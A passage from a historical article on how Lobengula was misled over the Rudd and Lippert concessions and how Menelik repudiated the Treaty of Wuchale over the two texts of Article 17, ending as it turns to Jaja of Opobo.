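| Promise, as Helm reported it | What the concession provided |
|---|---|
| To bring no more than ten white men to work in the country | No limit on numbers; the grantees could do whatever they thought necessary |
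| Not to dig anywhere near towns | Minerals throughout the king's dominions, except at Tati |
| To obey the laws of the country "and in fact be his people" | No mention of Ndebele law; steps against rivals had to be "lawful", without saying under whose law |

No clause openly contradicted the promises, so the difference was hard to notice when a translator read the text aloud. No sentence expressly allowed more than ten white men, but the general power let the grantees bring in as many as they thought necessary. It also let them dig a shaft beside a town if the gold was there. An English lawyer would ordinarily have treated the signed document as the whole bargain and given no weight to earlier conversations.

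Helm's letter is believable because it damaged a concession he wanted to survive, even though he had a reason to blame Rudd's omissions rather than his own translation. When he wrote it, the indunas were accusing him of hiding the concession's meaning.

Earlier agreements support him. In January 1884 Lobengula had given Leask's group permission to bring "a few white men to work and prospect for them", and that limit was in the text. The grant of July 1888 entitled Lobengula to half the proceeds "on the same principle as my own people work for me". He had therefore already agreed to a small number of miners living under him as his people. Rudd could have written the ten-man limit into the concession in one line.

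### Weighing the explanations

When Lobengula later disowned the concession, critics first blamed the interpreter. In April 1889, Hansard records, Henry Labouchere asked in the Commons whether the king was saying that the missionary had "erroneously interpreted the document to him". But Rudd and Thompson both describe the indunas arguing over whether to grant the whole country or a part, which they could hardly have done if Helm, the interpreter, had described a small grant, though both men had every reason to give this account. In October 1889, according to Cary, Lobengula accepted that the original matched the copy at Bulawayo but denied having understood that he was giving away all the gold, and said he had meant to allow one hole. His claim fits the spoken promises quite well, since ten white men could not have worked much more than that.

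The historian Stanlake Samkange went further and called Helm "a mere mercenary". The evidence for bribery is an offer of £200 a year to act for the concessionaires, which Thompson made on 9 November 1888, after the signing. Helm referred it to his directors, remarking that he assumed they would refuse, and they did. He did favour Rudd, because he thought one respectable company would keep out a rush of adventurers and might help his mission. This bias was a serious fault in an interpreter the king relied on, but nobody has shown that Helm was paid for it.

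The evidence on the indunas is better, since Thompson admitted promising gifts to two of them. Lotshe then rescued the talks and brought Thompson to the king. The gifts may explain how Thompson got his private hearing, but they do not explain why Lobengula agreed, since every concession seeker at Bulawayo gave presents.

Galbraith thinks spoken assurances most likely misrepresented the document's meaning. He also thinks Thompson gave them sincerely, unaware that Rhodes planned to settle white farmers in Mashonaland. Thompson's memoir makes this difficult to accept, because in it Rhodes greets him before the journey with talk of "securing the territory up to the Zambezi for the British nation". Rudd had written before leaving that their best chance of "a big thing" was a concession of the king's whole country, and as head of a gold-mining company he must have known that ten men could not mine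 it. Rhodes had already proposed to Robinson in July that a chartered company govern the region. Thompson may not have known the details, but it is hard to believe that Rudd expected the ten-man limit to last.

Some evidence suggests that Lobengula knew he was gambling. He had between 600 and 800 guns and almost no ammunition, and Rudd was offering more than any rival could. A single strong company might keep out both the Boers and the other concession hunters. Moffat thought that Lobengula was learning to play the Europeans off against each other and profit from it. The king granted exclusive rights in July and again in October, so he may not have regarded such grants as permanent. He also refused to let the indunas sign. Rudd supposed that the king thought they had already consented, but the historian Arthur Keppel-Jones suggests that he wanted a document he could more easily disown. In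 1889 Lobengula had Lotshe killed, allegedly for supporting the concession.

This fits Helm's letter better than it may seem, because Lobengula could have knowingly risked admitting ten miners in return for a thousand rifles and still have been deceived about the size of the risk. That is the most likely account, and it also explains why he would blame Lotshe and Thompson, the only people with him when he decided.

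### The version without the rifles

Rudd left Bulawayo by mule cart within hours of the signing. On the way he ran out of water, hid the concession and tied a letter to a tree in case he died, but San hunters saved him. He reached Rhodes in Kimberley on 19 November, and two days later they were in Cape Town with Robinson.

Robinson wanted to publish the concession at once. Rhodes wanted the guns safely in Bechuanaland first, because he feared an outcry, especially among the Boers, if white South Africans learned that he was arming the Ndebele. Rudd therefore prepared a version that omitted the guns, which were the main payment to Lobengula. Rhodes approved it, and so did Robinson, the high commissioner whose sanction Lobengula was supposed to seek before parting with territory. The version published in the *Cape Times* and *Cape Argus* on 24 November gave the price as a large monthly payment,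 "a gunboat for defensive purposes on the Zambesi, and other services".

The secret lasted less than four weeks. Hansard records that on 20 December a member of the Commons asked whether the payment included a large supply of arms. The minister replied that the high commissioner had no power to sanction Lobengula's concessions, because Lobengula was "an independent King".

Two days after the altered text appeared, the Cape press carried a notice in Lobengula's name. It announced that he had disposed of all the mining rights in "Matabeleland, Mashonaland and adjoining territories" and warned other concession seekers to stay away. Rudd's party probably wrote the notice, since they had most to gain from the warning and "adjoining territories" comes from the concession itself. If the words were Lobengula's, they are hard to reconcile with his later claim that he had granted a single hole.

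## Lobengula's attempts to cancel the concession

Lobengula spent most of 1889 trying to get out of the concession he had put his mark to the previous October. He announced its suspension in a newspaper, had his indunas investigate it, refused the rifles, and sent envoys and letters to Queen Victoria. These efforts could succeed only if somebody in London believed him, but he could not write and had no representative in Europe. He relied on other people to write, translate and carry his messages. They could change or delay what he said, and most of them wanted either to save Rhodes's concession or to get one of their own.

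### The notice and the inquiry

Newspaper reports of the concession reached Bulawayo in mid-January 1889. William Tainton, a white resident who opposed Rudd's party, translated one for the king. Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Land and the British South Africa Company* quotes Tainton as saying that the king had sold his country, and that the grantees could depose him with an armed force and dig in his gardens and towns. Lobengula had Helm read out the copy of the concession kept at Bulawayo, and Helm correctly pointed out that none of this was in it. However, the general power it gave the grantees could have covered the digging. The king then wanted to dictate an announcement. Helm refused to write it, so Tainton did.

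The notice appeared in the *Bechuanaland News* on 2 February. In it, the king cited "a great misunderstanding" and suspended all action under the concession while he investigated. According to Hansard, when Labouchere read the notice to the Commons in April, the colonial under-secretary, Baron de Worms, replied that the government could not judge whether it was authentic. He thought that if it was, Rudd's competitors had obtained it. His suspicion was reasonable in Tainton's case, but the king had asked Helm first.

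The inquiry opened on 11 March. Lobengula stayed nearby while his indunas questioned Helm and Thompson for several days. Thompson insisted that the concession covered only minerals and whatever was needed to extract them. William Mzisi, a Fengu man from the Cape who had seen the diamond mines at Kimberley, told the council that mining would take thousands of men, not the handful the king imagined. He challenged Thompson's distinction between minerals and land, asking, "how can you dig for gold without it, is it not in the land?" Thompson could not separate the two and confirmed that the grantees could dig anywhere in the country.

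Mzisi had recognized the main problem with the concession because he had seen an industrial mine. On the fourth day the indunas asked two other missionaries whether exclusive mining rights elsewhere sold for similar sums, as Helm claimed. The missionaries said no, and the indunas concluded that somebody was lying. But Rudd was out of reach, his side held the original document, and no British official had to act on the council's findings.

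### The rifles and the money

The first 500 rifles arrived in early April, and Lobengula refused them. Leander Starr Jameson, a doctor and close friend of Rhodes who had once treated the king, left them under canvas at Maguire's camp. Many later writers say that Lobengula accepted the rifles, but Cary finds that all the evidence is against this. Rutherfoord Harris, one of Rhodes's agents, wrote that if the king took the guns he would "legally complete our concession", and in September Rhodes offered another agent £2,000 to get Lobengula to take them and ratify the grant.

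But Lobengula kept accepting the £100 a month. He may have seen it as another present, since Moffat reckoned that various concession seekers had given the king at least £500 in gold in two months. Under the written terms, only a failure to pay could end the grant, so refusing the rifles did not cancel it. Lobengula had also let Maguire lead an Ndebele force to turn back a rival prospector, Alfred Haggard. The concession required the king to give such help against competitors, so his repudiation looked incomplete. Labouchere raised the incident in the Commons on 26 March, according to Hansard.

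### The embassy to Queen Victoria

Lobengula had begun his appeal to London before the newspaper reports arrived. In late 1888 he asked Maund, the rival syndicate's agent, to take two indunas, Mshete (about sixty) and Babayane (about seventy-five), to England to find out whether the Queen existed. Maund wrote down the king's letter to her and sent it to Helm. According to Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Why Lobengula sent envoys to Queen Victoria in the late nineteenth century*, Helm replaced a request for a British protectorate with a request for help against the king's enemies. The letter contained a complaint about white men who asked to dig for gold, but it did not name Rudd.

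Helm's change may have mattered because it meant the British government did not have to answer the request for a protectorate, though a government so anxious to avoid expense would probably have declined it. In April de Worms told the Commons that Britain could only advise Lobengula about concessions, because his country was "not under our protection".

At Kimberley, Rhodes offered Maund money and a position to change sides. Maund refused, and Rhodes said he would have Robinson stop him. When the party reached Cape Town in mid-January, Robinson cabled London that the envoys were not indunas or even headmen, and passed on Shippard's opinion that Maund was "mendacious". Lord Knutsford, the colonial secretary, had meanwhile suggested that Maund's employers, Lord Gifford and George Cawston, join forces with Rhodes. Once they agreed, Robinson changed his account and said the envoys were headmen.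 On 2 February he advised London to let them sail, adding that they only wanted to see whether England and the Queen existed and had "no other message".

By then Maund's employers no longer had any interest in exposing the concession. The envoys went to the Colonial Office on 1 March and met the Queen at Windsor the next day, according to South African History Online. They also saw the gold in the Bank of England and ten thousand soldiers on manoeuvres at Aldershot. Parsons finds in *Southern African royalty and delegates visit Queen Victoria, 1882–95* that on nearly every such visit the Queen received the Africans warmly and the Colonial Office refused to consider their case.

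Knutsford's written reply of 26 March nevertheless contained good advice. He warned Lobengula not to believe gold seekers who claimed the Queen's authority, and not to give the first arrivals too much: "A King gives a stranger an ox, not his whole herd of cattle". But Lobengula had made his grant five months earlier, and Knutsford did not say whether he could take it back. Knutsford also told him to write to the Queen through the high commissioner, who was still Robinson. He said that the Queen trusted Robinson fully and that anyone who advised Lobengula otherwise was deceiving him.

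Ministers were already moving away from this advice. Hansard records that on 15 March de Worms said they would recommend that Lobengula give no individuals a monopoly. On 2 April, a week after Knutsford signed the letter, de Worms told the Commons that the best policy might be "uniting all valid concessions under one control".

### Two letters and a charter

Lobengula repudiated the concession most plainly in a letter to the Queen dated 23 April 1889, which the trader James Fairbairn wrote for him. He said that the indunas would not recognise the concession because it contained "neither my words nor the words of those who got it", and that he had demanded the original and was still waiting for it. The letter reached London in June, when the Colonial Office was about to approve a charter for Rhodes's company.

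Maguire, who was in London, objected that no impartial missionary had witnessed Lobengula's letter. In response to the king's request for the original concession, he wrote that Rhodes's side had sent for it and that Lobengula had said he would be satisfied if it matched the copy. As Cary points out, the real issue was whether the king had understood what he was giving away, which matching documents could not settle. Jameson produced a matching original that October. Meanwhile, Moffat summoned Fairbairn and the other two traders who had witnessed the letter and told them that messages to the Queen should go "through me".

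Hole doubted that a letter Fairbairn had written expressed Lobengula's own ideas. That doubt is fair for any single letter, since Fairbairn was himself a concession hunter. But the king made much the same complaint through Tainton in January and again on 10 August, in a letter that Moffat witnessed. In the August letter, which Zimbabwe Field Guide prints, he asked the Queen not to believe any report that he had parted with all his country. Moffat favoured Rhodes and had no reason to invent this.

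The August letter went to Shippard for forwarding, roughly as Knutsford had advised, and took about eleven weeks to reach London, compared with about eight for the April letter, which had bypassed Moffat. Lord Salisbury had approved the charter by the end of June, and the Queen granted it on 29 October 1889, within days of the August letter's arrival.

In March the Colonial Office had thought it could not sanction the concession, partly because Lobengula had suspended it. Salisbury changed course mainly because he feared Portugal or Germany would take the region, and Rhodes offered to occupy it at no cost to the Treasury. The merger had also removed the best-financed opposition. Rhodes paid Leask £2,000 and a tenth share in the Rudd Concession for most of his own earlier grant, and gave Fairbairn and another partner £300 a year each. The payments did not silence them completely, since Fairbairn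 still wrote the April letter. Other white residents at Bulawayo had been promised smaller concessions under Rudd's. In June the secretary of Maund's company explained that they must remain dependent on it, "thus ensuring their loyalty".

The charter created the British South Africa Company, with a capital of £1 million and the Duke of Abercorn as chairman. It gave investors, the holders of the smaller concessions and the ministers who had approved it reasons to defend Lobengula's grant, whatever he said about it. In September Rhodes wrote to Maund, who by then worked for him, that the government would uphold the company even if the king made trouble. He wrote that people in London understood that "savage potentates frequently repudiate". If so, another protest from Lobengula would only confirm their expectations.

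In 1891 officials discovered that the company had not owned the concession when it received its charter. Rhodes, Rudd and their partners had left the concession with the Central Search Association, which changed its name and then sold it to the chartered company for a million shares. The officials advised Knutsford to consider revoking the charter, but the government took no action.

### The occupation of Mashonaland

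In January 1890 a party of Royal Horse Guards brought Lobengula a second letter from the Queen. It advised him to deal with "one approved body of white men", which reversed her earlier advice about the ox. It also appointed Moffat to live with him as her representative, though Lobengula had declined one in his August letter.

Jameson had seen an advance copy of the letter and disliked it. He gave instructions for the spoken translation to use "thinking" and "reporting" where the English had "understanding" and "deciding". Moffat read the letter out, Denis Doyle of the company translated it, and Jameson reported that they had followed his instructions. The evidence is the company's own correspondence, which Cary quotes. Lobengula complained that Rhodes had put the words into the Queen's mouth.

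By then Jameson had stopped asking the king to confirm the Rudd Concession and was asking for a place to start digging. In December 1889 Lobengula allowed prospecting near Tati. According to Jameson, he also waved a hand towards Mashonaland when asked where the company might look next. Cary gives this gesture little weight, since nobody else confirmed it and a wave in almost any direction could have been taken that way. Meanwhile, Rhodes was preparing for war. Under an agreement dated 7 December, Frank Johnson, who had prospected for Lobengula's gold in 1887, was to lead an armed attack on the king.

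Rhodes finally chose a less risky plan, proposed by the hunter Selous, to build a new road around the Ndebele heartland. In the spring of 1890 Jameson asked Lobengula whether he refused to allow it. "No, I do not refuse, but let Rhodes come," the king answered. Jameson told Harris that this was as good as a ratification. Rhodes did not come, but a column of nearly 700 armed men, with artillery and a searchlight, marched in and raised the British flag at Fort Salisbury, now Harare, on 13 September. The company had promised each of its 196 pioneers a farm of about 3,000 acres, though the concession gave the company no land.

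### The Lippert concession

Eduard Lippert, a Hamburg businessman, saw that the company could not grant valid titles to those farms. He was an estranged cousin of Alfred Beit, Rhodes's partner, and Lobengula believed he was Rhodes's enemy. In April 1891 Lippert's agent, Edward Renny-Tailyour, announced that the king had granted Lippert control of land, banking and a mint for £1,000 plus £500 a year. The Rudd Concession barred Lobengula from granting land without its grantees' consent, but he wanted to set the white men against each other and slow the company down.

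The grant was poorly documented. Zimbabwe Field Guide describes two sheets. One bore the king's seal and the witnesses' names, and the other supposedly held a draft whose contents only Renny-Tailyour knew. Some said Lobengula thought he was dealing with a son of Theophilus Shepstone, a well-known Natal official. Lippert still asked the company for £250,000. Rhodes and the new high commissioner, Sir Henry Loch, called the grant a fraud, and Renny-Tailyour was briefly under arrest.

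Beit feared that a court might side with Lippert, and the company needed Lippert's grant. On 12 September 1891 Rudd agreed to buy it on condition that Lippert first returned to Bulawayo and had the king confirm it in proper form. Lippert would receive 75 square miles in Matabeleland, which the company did not own, 50,000 shares in two companies, and £5,000 in cash.

The plan depended on Lobengula continuing to believe that Lippert and Rhodes were enemies. Loch therefore told Moffat not to change his attitude to Lippert "too abruptly", and to "profess indifference" if the king asked. Moffat wrote to Rhodes that the plan was "detestable, whether viewed in the light of policy or morality", but he went along with it, reasoning that Lobengula was no more trustworthy than Lippert.

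On 17 November Lobengula sealed the new text. For the same payments, it gave Lippert the sole right for a hundred years to lay out and lease farms and towns, grant certificates of occupation in the king's name, and collect rents and taxes. These rights applied only where the British South Africa Company operated, then or later. They covered exactly the land for which the company needed title, though the king would have seen them as a way of putting a hostile landlord over Rhodes's settlers. Moffat certified the document as "a full and exact expression" of the king's wishes.

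Lippert sold the grant to Rudd on 24 December, and Rudd transferred it to the company in February 1892. The British government approved the following month. Lobengula found out from Moffat in May. Moffat reported that the king could not understand how it had happened, because he thought the two interests "entirely irreconcilable".

Lippert himself did not claim to have bought the country. In 1920 a minister confirmed that Lippert had written that Lobengula denied giving up his sovereign rights over the land (Hansard, 1920). The Privy Council had ruled in 1918 that the concession was worthless as a title deed.

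### The war of 1893

The company's title to land in Mashonaland now depended on Lobengula's authority there. A minister acknowledged this in the Commons in May 1893, defending the Lippert purchase on the ground that the king controlled Mashonaland "as paramount Chief". But the company would not let him exercise that control. It insisted on a border between his kingdom and its territory and told him to stop raiding the Shona, whom he regarded as his subjects. In late 1891 his men had killed a Shona chief, Nemakonde, for dealing with white people without permission and withholding tribute.

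In July 1893 an Ndebele force killed Shona people around Fort Victoria, one of the company's settlements. Jameson, who now administered Mashonaland, ordered the force to leave and then prepared for war. On 13 August Lobengula finally refused his £100, calling it "the price of my blood". The next day Jameson signed a secret agreement with the settlers at Fort Victoria, which promised each volunteer for an invasion of Matabeleland about 6,000 acres, twenty gold claims and a share of the king's cattle.

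Lobengula wrote to the Queen again and sent Mshete towards England a second time. Loch held the envoys at Cape Town for a few days and then sent them home. The company's troops advanced in October, and their Maxim machine guns broke the attacks of a much larger Ndebele army. Lobengula burned Bulawayo on 3 November and fled north, where he died, reportedly of smallpox, in January 1894. The volunteers soon marked out their farms across the centre of the Ndebele country, including its villages and gardens.

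## The Treaty of Wuchale and its two texts

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia also repudiated a European treaty in the early 1890s, and unlike Lobengula, he succeeded. His dispute with Italy was over one verb in a treaty written in two languages.

### The bargain of May 1889

Emperor Yohannes IV died fighting Sudanese forces in March 1889. Menelik, king of Shewa in central Ethiopia, and Yohannes's son Mengesha, in the north, both claimed the throne. Italy had occupied the Red Sea port of Massawa in 1885 and wanted the highlands behind it. It had long supported Menelik as a counterweight to Yohannes. Count Pietro Antonelli, Italy's agent at Menelik's court, had made a treaty with him in 1883 and now brought a longer draft from Rome. Antonelli and Menelik signed it on 2 May 1889 at Wuchale, where Menelik had his camp.

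*Treaty of Wuchale*, a transcription from the University of Parma, gives the full Italian text. The text calls Menelik "King of Kings of Ethiopia", the title Mengesha disputed. Article 6 allowed only the emperor to bring arms through Massawa, with Italian soldiers escorting the caravans to the border. This was useful against a rival in the north, though Italy could always stop the caravans. In return, Article 3 placed Asmara, Halai and Saganeiti on the Italian side of a new border. Menelik's power lay well to the south, so he barely controlled the land he was giving up.

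The loan came in October, when Menelik's cousin Makonnen agreed an additional convention in Italy. According to *Treaty of Wichale / Uccialli*, a footnoted blog article, the customs revenue of Harar secured the loan. Menelik would receive half in silver, and the other half would stay in an Italian bank to pay for his purchases in Europe. The convention also based the border on "actual possession", which favoured whichever side had troops in place. Roberto Battaglia, an Italian historian of the war that followed, thought that if Europeans ever set a trap for Africans, it was this clause.

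### One article, two verbs

Article 17 dealt with Menelik's relations with other governments. The table follows the literal translations in Sven Rubenson's *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (1964), the study that began the modern debate.

| | Italian text | Amharic text |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of the whole | The emperor agrees to use Italy's government for all his dealings with other powers. | The emperor can correspond with Europe's kings through Italy, on whatever he likes. |
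| Verb | *consente di servirsi*, "consents to avail himself" | *yichalachewal*, "it shall be possible for him" |
| Matters covered | "all negotiations of affairs which he might have" | "all the matters which he wants" |
| Other parties | "other powers or governments" | "the kings of Europe" |

In the Italian text, Menelik took on an obligation by "consenting". A foreign minister who received a letter from him could return it and tell him to apply through Rome, and Italy could decide what to pass on. The article could therefore have the effect of a protection treaty without using the word "protectorate". In the Amharic text, the obligation fell on Italy, which had to help when Menelik asked, while he remained free to write to anyone by any route. The two texts are still easily confused, as in the English version printed with the Parma transcription, which translates the Italian verb as "can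 use", the meaning of the Amharic.

Article 19 made the conflict harder to settle. The Italian version declared that the two texts agreed perfectly and had the same authority. The shorter Amharic version stated that the treaty, once completed in exactly matching copies, "shall be a faithful witness". Neither version specified what would happen if the copies did not match. Italy could not dismiss the Amharic version as a mere translation, because it had accepted that version as equally official.

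### How Menelik found out

King Umberto of Italy ratified the treaty on 29 September 1889. Twelve days later Francesco Crispi, his prime minister and foreign minister, notified thirteen governments of Article 17, relying on Article 34 of the Berlin Act, which covered the announcement of coastal protectorates. Most accepted the Italian claim, but Russia and the Ottoman Empire objected. Rubenson found evidence in the Italian archives of difficulties that the government had left out of its published documents.

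Menelik was meanwhile writing to European heads of state himself. On the day he signed the treaty, he wrote to Queen Victoria. Makonnen carried the letter to Europe, where the Italian government held it back until Britain had acknowledged the notification. In July Menelik sent a letter to the French president through a Frenchman named Savouré. On 14 December he wrote to Victoria, to the German emperor Wilhelm II and to the French president again, telling Wilhelm that he had written to "all the great kingdoms of Europe". He is unlikely to have told Wilhelm this if he thought he had promised to correspond only through Rome.

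Crispi heard about the direct letters in February 1890 and wanted Antonelli, who was then with Menelik at Mekele in the north, to protest. Antonelli later recounted that Menelik asked him whether he had to use the Italian government out of friendship or out of obligation. "It is because of friendship and regard", Antonelli answered, adding that if these failed, Menelik could do as he liked. Antonelli told the Italian parliament in 1893 that he had delivered the protest and that Menelik had apologised in writing. Rubenson could not find the apology among the published papers and doubted that it had ever existed.

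The replies from Europe exposed the difference between the two texts. In March 1890 Wilhelm wrote that he had learned of the treaty with his "true friend and ally" Umberto, and that the Italian government would surely consider Menelik's wishes. Victoria also mentioned the treaty in her reply. When these letters reached Menelik that summer, his court compared the two versions of Article 17. Count Augusto Salimbeni, Italy's representative there, wrote in his diary that the wording made "a real difference".

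Menelik protested to Umberto in August and wrote to the other powers in October. Britain did not answer him but passed his letter to Crispi, who told Antonelli that London had treated it as "a matter of no importance".

### The talks of 1890–91

Antonelli returned to Ethiopia to negotiate. On 12 December 1890 Crispi instructed him that Menelik must explicitly accept Italian representation as a condition of any settlement of the border, where Italian troops had been advancing. Rubenson's *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* (1966) reproduces the instruction and Antonelli's report of Menelik's answer. On 20 January 1891, after a long council with his chiefs, Menelik offered either to keep Article 17 as it stood in Amharic or to drop it without replacing it with another article or agreement.

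Either choice would have let Italy keep the territory, trade preference and friendship promised in the other articles. But Crispi wanted the one concession that Menelik refused to make. Crispi fell from office on 31 January for unrelated reasons, the talks collapsed in February, and Antonelli left Ethiopia for good.

On 27 February 1893 Menelik denounced the whole treaty and informed the European governments. He timed this carefully. Article 16 let either side seek changes after five years if it gave a year's notice, and he gave notice fourteen months before the five years were up. However, the article allowed only for modification, not termination, and provided that every territorial concession would stand.

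Italy replied that no African ruler could denounce a treaty cited in the notification of a protectorate. According to *Ethiopia, International Law and the First World War*, the Russian foreign minister, Nikolay Giers, rejected this argument in Menelik's case. He wrote that Ethiopia's rulers were powerful Christian kings who exchanged embassies and had once fought Britain. Giers was making an exception for Ethiopia and did not challenge the rule for other African rulers.

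### Rubenson and Giglio on what Antonelli did

For decades Italian writers blamed Ethiopian bad faith or Menelik's interpreter, Yosef Neguse. Tomaso Sillani, writing in 1936 as Italy completed its second invasion, thought Italian good faith was beyond doubt because Yosef had made the translation. Luca dei Sabelli claimed in the same decade that Menelik had known exactly what he was signing.

Rubenson reversed the charge. Carlo Giglio's *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (1965) disagreed with him about most of what followed from the treaty, but agreed about the most important conversation, in which Menelik refused an obligation and Antonelli agreed that the article should express only an option. Giglio also accepted that the Amharic text recorded this correctly. The question was therefore why the Italian text still had the verb from the draft Antonelli had brought from Rome.

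Giglio argued that Antonelli gave more weight to spoken understandings than to written ones and simply left *consente* in place. This is hard to reconcile with Antonelli's description of the drafting. He told Menelik in January 1891 that he had entered the emperor's corrections in the Italian text step by step while the interpreter did the same in Amharic, and that there were so many corrections that both texts had to be copied out again. He had also assured Crispi that he had explained every article word for word. An envoy working that closely should have noticed that the most important concession on Article 17 was missing from his own copy.

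Antonelli's knowledge of Amharic is less certain. Encyclopaedia Africana's *Antonelli, Pietro*, which Rubenson also wrote, states that Antonelli knew the language, and in 1886 he reported that he had supervised the correction of faulty translations. Yet in 1888 Menelik kept Yosef in the room for an interview so secret that Antonelli had to swear to reveal nothing. Antonelli may have known enough Amharic for ordinary business but not trusted himself with a treaty. How well he knew it makes little difference, because he did not need Amharic to know what he had agreed to aloud, and the text he failed to correct was the Italian one.

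Yosef handled Menelik's relations with foreigners because he knew French, according to the entry *Yosef Nǝguśe* in Beta Masaheft, a research database of Ethiopian manuscripts. He told Salimbeni that Antonelli had dictated the treaty in French. If so, Yosef may never have compared his Amharic text with the Italian.

Rubenson's best evidence in Yosef's favour is the treaty of 1883. Its Amharic text stated that it "shall be possible" for Menelik to send business to European governments through Italian officials on the coast. The Amharic text of Wuchale uses the same verb, changed only from "you" to "he". Italian drafts from 1879 onward had also given Menelik the option of having Italy forward his messages. Yosef repeated an arrangement that both sides knew, and the Italian draft of 1889 departed from it.

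Salimbeni is a valuable witness because he did not want to reach this conclusion. He owed Antonelli a good deal and wrote that he had done "everything possible" to blame Yosef. In October 1890 he admitted in a private letter that Yosef's details had left him with no reply. He said he now understood that one wins splendid diplomatic successes by putting what Italy wants in the Italian text and what Menelik wants in the Amharic, and "those who come later will think about it".

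The drafts that might settle the matter are missing. Antonelli invited his superiors to look at them, so they probably existed, but Rubenson did not find them in the ministries' archives or among Crispi's papers.

### Did Italy intend a protectorate, and did it get one?

Giglio argued that the Italian government originally wanted to outrank the other powers in Ethiopia, not to establish a protectorate. It planned to do this by obliging Menelik to communicate with them through Italy, and it had authorised Antonelli to change or drop the article that required this. On this account, Crispi caused the dispute in October 1889, against Antonelli's advice, when he saw that the Berlin Act might let him use the article to claim a protectorate.

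The freedom to drop the article supports Giglio's view, since a government set on a protectorate would not readily have given it up. But an intermediary that Menelik was forbidden to bypass would control his foreign relations. Rubenson replied that the Italian wording, if valid, created something that "in substance amounted to a protectorate", whatever Rome called it, and that Antonelli could hardly have missed this. Most likely, Rome asked for control of Menelik's diplomacy in the draft without expecting to insist on it, and Crispi then had an Italian text in which Menelik appeared to have agreed. By the time Crispi's government was holding back the letter to Victoria, it was clearly engaged in deception.

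Giglio and Rubenson also disagreed about the legal result. Giglio conceded that Article 34 did not apply, because Ethiopia was not on the African coast, and that no one could base a protectorate on the wording of Article 17. He nevertheless argued that the other powers' acknowledgement of the notice had created an Italian protectorate that lasted until 1896. Rubenson argued that the notice and the replies to it rested entirely on Article 17. Menelik had never agreed to the Italian version, so it was void, and there was no protectorate for the other powers to acknowledge. Italy also never controlled Ethiopia's foreign or internal affairs in practice. Rubenson therefore concluded that Adwa did not end the protectorate, because "it had never existed".

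Rubenson's argument is stronger. Acknowledgement could settle matters among the European governments, which might agree not to compete with Italy in Ethiopia. But Giglio's argument requires it to bind Menelik too, although he was not a party to it and objected as soon as he heard of it. Giglio's theory does, however, accurately describe Britain's behaviour. In 1891 and 1894, Britain agreed with Italy on spheres of influence around Ethiopia without Menelik's consent, and he protested that territory in the second agreement, including Harar, was his.

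Giglio wrote a whole book on the article, *L'articolo XVII del trattato di Uccialli* (1968), but later work has mostly moved towards Rubenson's view. Hatem Elliesie's 2017 study in German reprints the treaty with facsimiles of the Amharic original and draws on Amharic and Arabic sources. Elliesie concludes that Italy deliberately deceived Menelik and that the treaty was legally ineffective. Sippel (2019), reviewing the book, singles out its comparison of the two languages and its attention to the Ethiopian side. Brüne (2019), also reviewing it, finds the study convincing but points out that scholars still disagree and that legal arguments can serve interests too.

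Ethiopian writers had little difficulty with the meaning of Article 17. Afewerq Gebre Yesus, whose life of Menelik appeared in Rome in 1910, presented it as optional for the emperor, and Atme Giyorgis paraphrased it with the words "if we so desire". Milkias and Metaferia's *The Battle of Adwa* (2005), a collection by Ethiopian scholars, discusses the treaty under the heading "Italy's Chicanery". By contrast, *Ethiopia, International Law and the First World War* calls the treaty a prime example of poor legal workmanship by advisers whose language skills were overstretched, but also holds that Antonelli assumed Menelik would eventually accept the Italian reading. The second explanation fits the evidence better. Antonelli seems to have gambled that friendship, or Menelik's need for arms, would bring the emperor to accept that reading before anyone compared the texts.

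### Why the repudiation held

Menelik could produce an official text in Amharic, which he read, under the seal of the Italian envoy, Antonelli. He therefore did not have to prove what Antonelli had said in the tent at Wuchale, whereas Lobengula had to argue about what people had told him before he signed. Menelik's opponents could not dismiss his complaint as a native ruler's change of mind without explaining the Amharic text. He also had a secretariat experienced in foreign correspondence. When the quarrel made his usual channels awkward, he wrote to Italy in French through Alfred Ilg, a Swiss engineer in his service.

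Menelik's direct letters exposed the deception but won him little help. Germany referred him back to Italy, and Britain passed his protest to the Italian government. Only Russia and France had reasons of their own to encourage him, and France did so less openly. Without an army, he might have lost control of his foreign policy to an Italian resident, however well documented his grievance was.

Menelik owed his army partly to the treaty. Italy had supplied him with weapons, money and the recognition that helped him secure the throne, and he bought more rifles through the French port on the Gulf of Tadjoura. Vico Mantegazza, an Italian journalist, complained in 1896 that Menelik had taken all he wanted from Italy and then "threw off the mask". Mantegazza was right that Italy had helped arm Menelik, but he ignored the dispute over Article 17.

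Italian forces pushed into northern Ethiopia in 1895. On 1 March 1896, near the town of Adwa, Menelik's much larger army destroyed the force under General Oreste Baratieri and took about 3,000 Italian prisoners. Crispi, who had returned to power in 1893, resigned within days.

Even then Italy tried to keep something of Article 17. Its first peace offer, on 11 March, gave up the treaty but asked Menelik to promise that he would accept no other power's protection. He refused, since the promise would have let Italy restrict his foreign relations again. In August Italy dropped the condition. The Treaty of Addis Ababa, signed on 26 October 1896, annulled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia's "absolute and unlimited independence". Italy paid ten million lire for the prisoners' upkeep but kept its colony of Eritrea, including Asmara and other highland territory that Menelik had sold in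 1889.

Menelik was more careful with the next treaty, which he signed in Amharic and English with the British envoy James Rennell Rodd in May 1897. In a letter annexed to it, which The Hongkong Government Gazette (1898) printed as *The Emperor Menelek to Mr. Rodd*, he explained that he had no interpreter whose English was good enough to compare the two versions. He therefore enclosed a French translation to be "the witness between us" if they were ever found to differ.

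## African rulers who used treaties for their own ends

Menelik could insist on his own reading of a treaty because he had an army to back him. Rulers without one also bargained hard, and some asked for British protection before any agent offered it. They wanted help against a neighbour, a rival at home or a particular company, and they tried to limit what they gave in return. Jaja of Opobo, Khama III of the Ngwato and Lewanika of the Lozi all dealt with Britain in this way. Jaja secured the most precise wording but died in exile, while Khama and Lewanika ruled until their deaths.

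### Jaja of Opobo and the missing article

Jaja had been a slave in the royal house of Bonny, in the Niger delta. He became a rich palm oil trader, fought Bonny's king and set up his own state at Opobo, where he controlled the river between the inland markets and the European ships. According to Lobban (2021), in *Removing Rulers in the Niger Delta, 1887–1897*, Britain's 1873 treaty with Jaja acknowledged him as king, barred Europeans from opening trading posts in Opobo and closed the river to traders above a certain point. These terms suited Britain at the time because protecting traders inland would have cost money.

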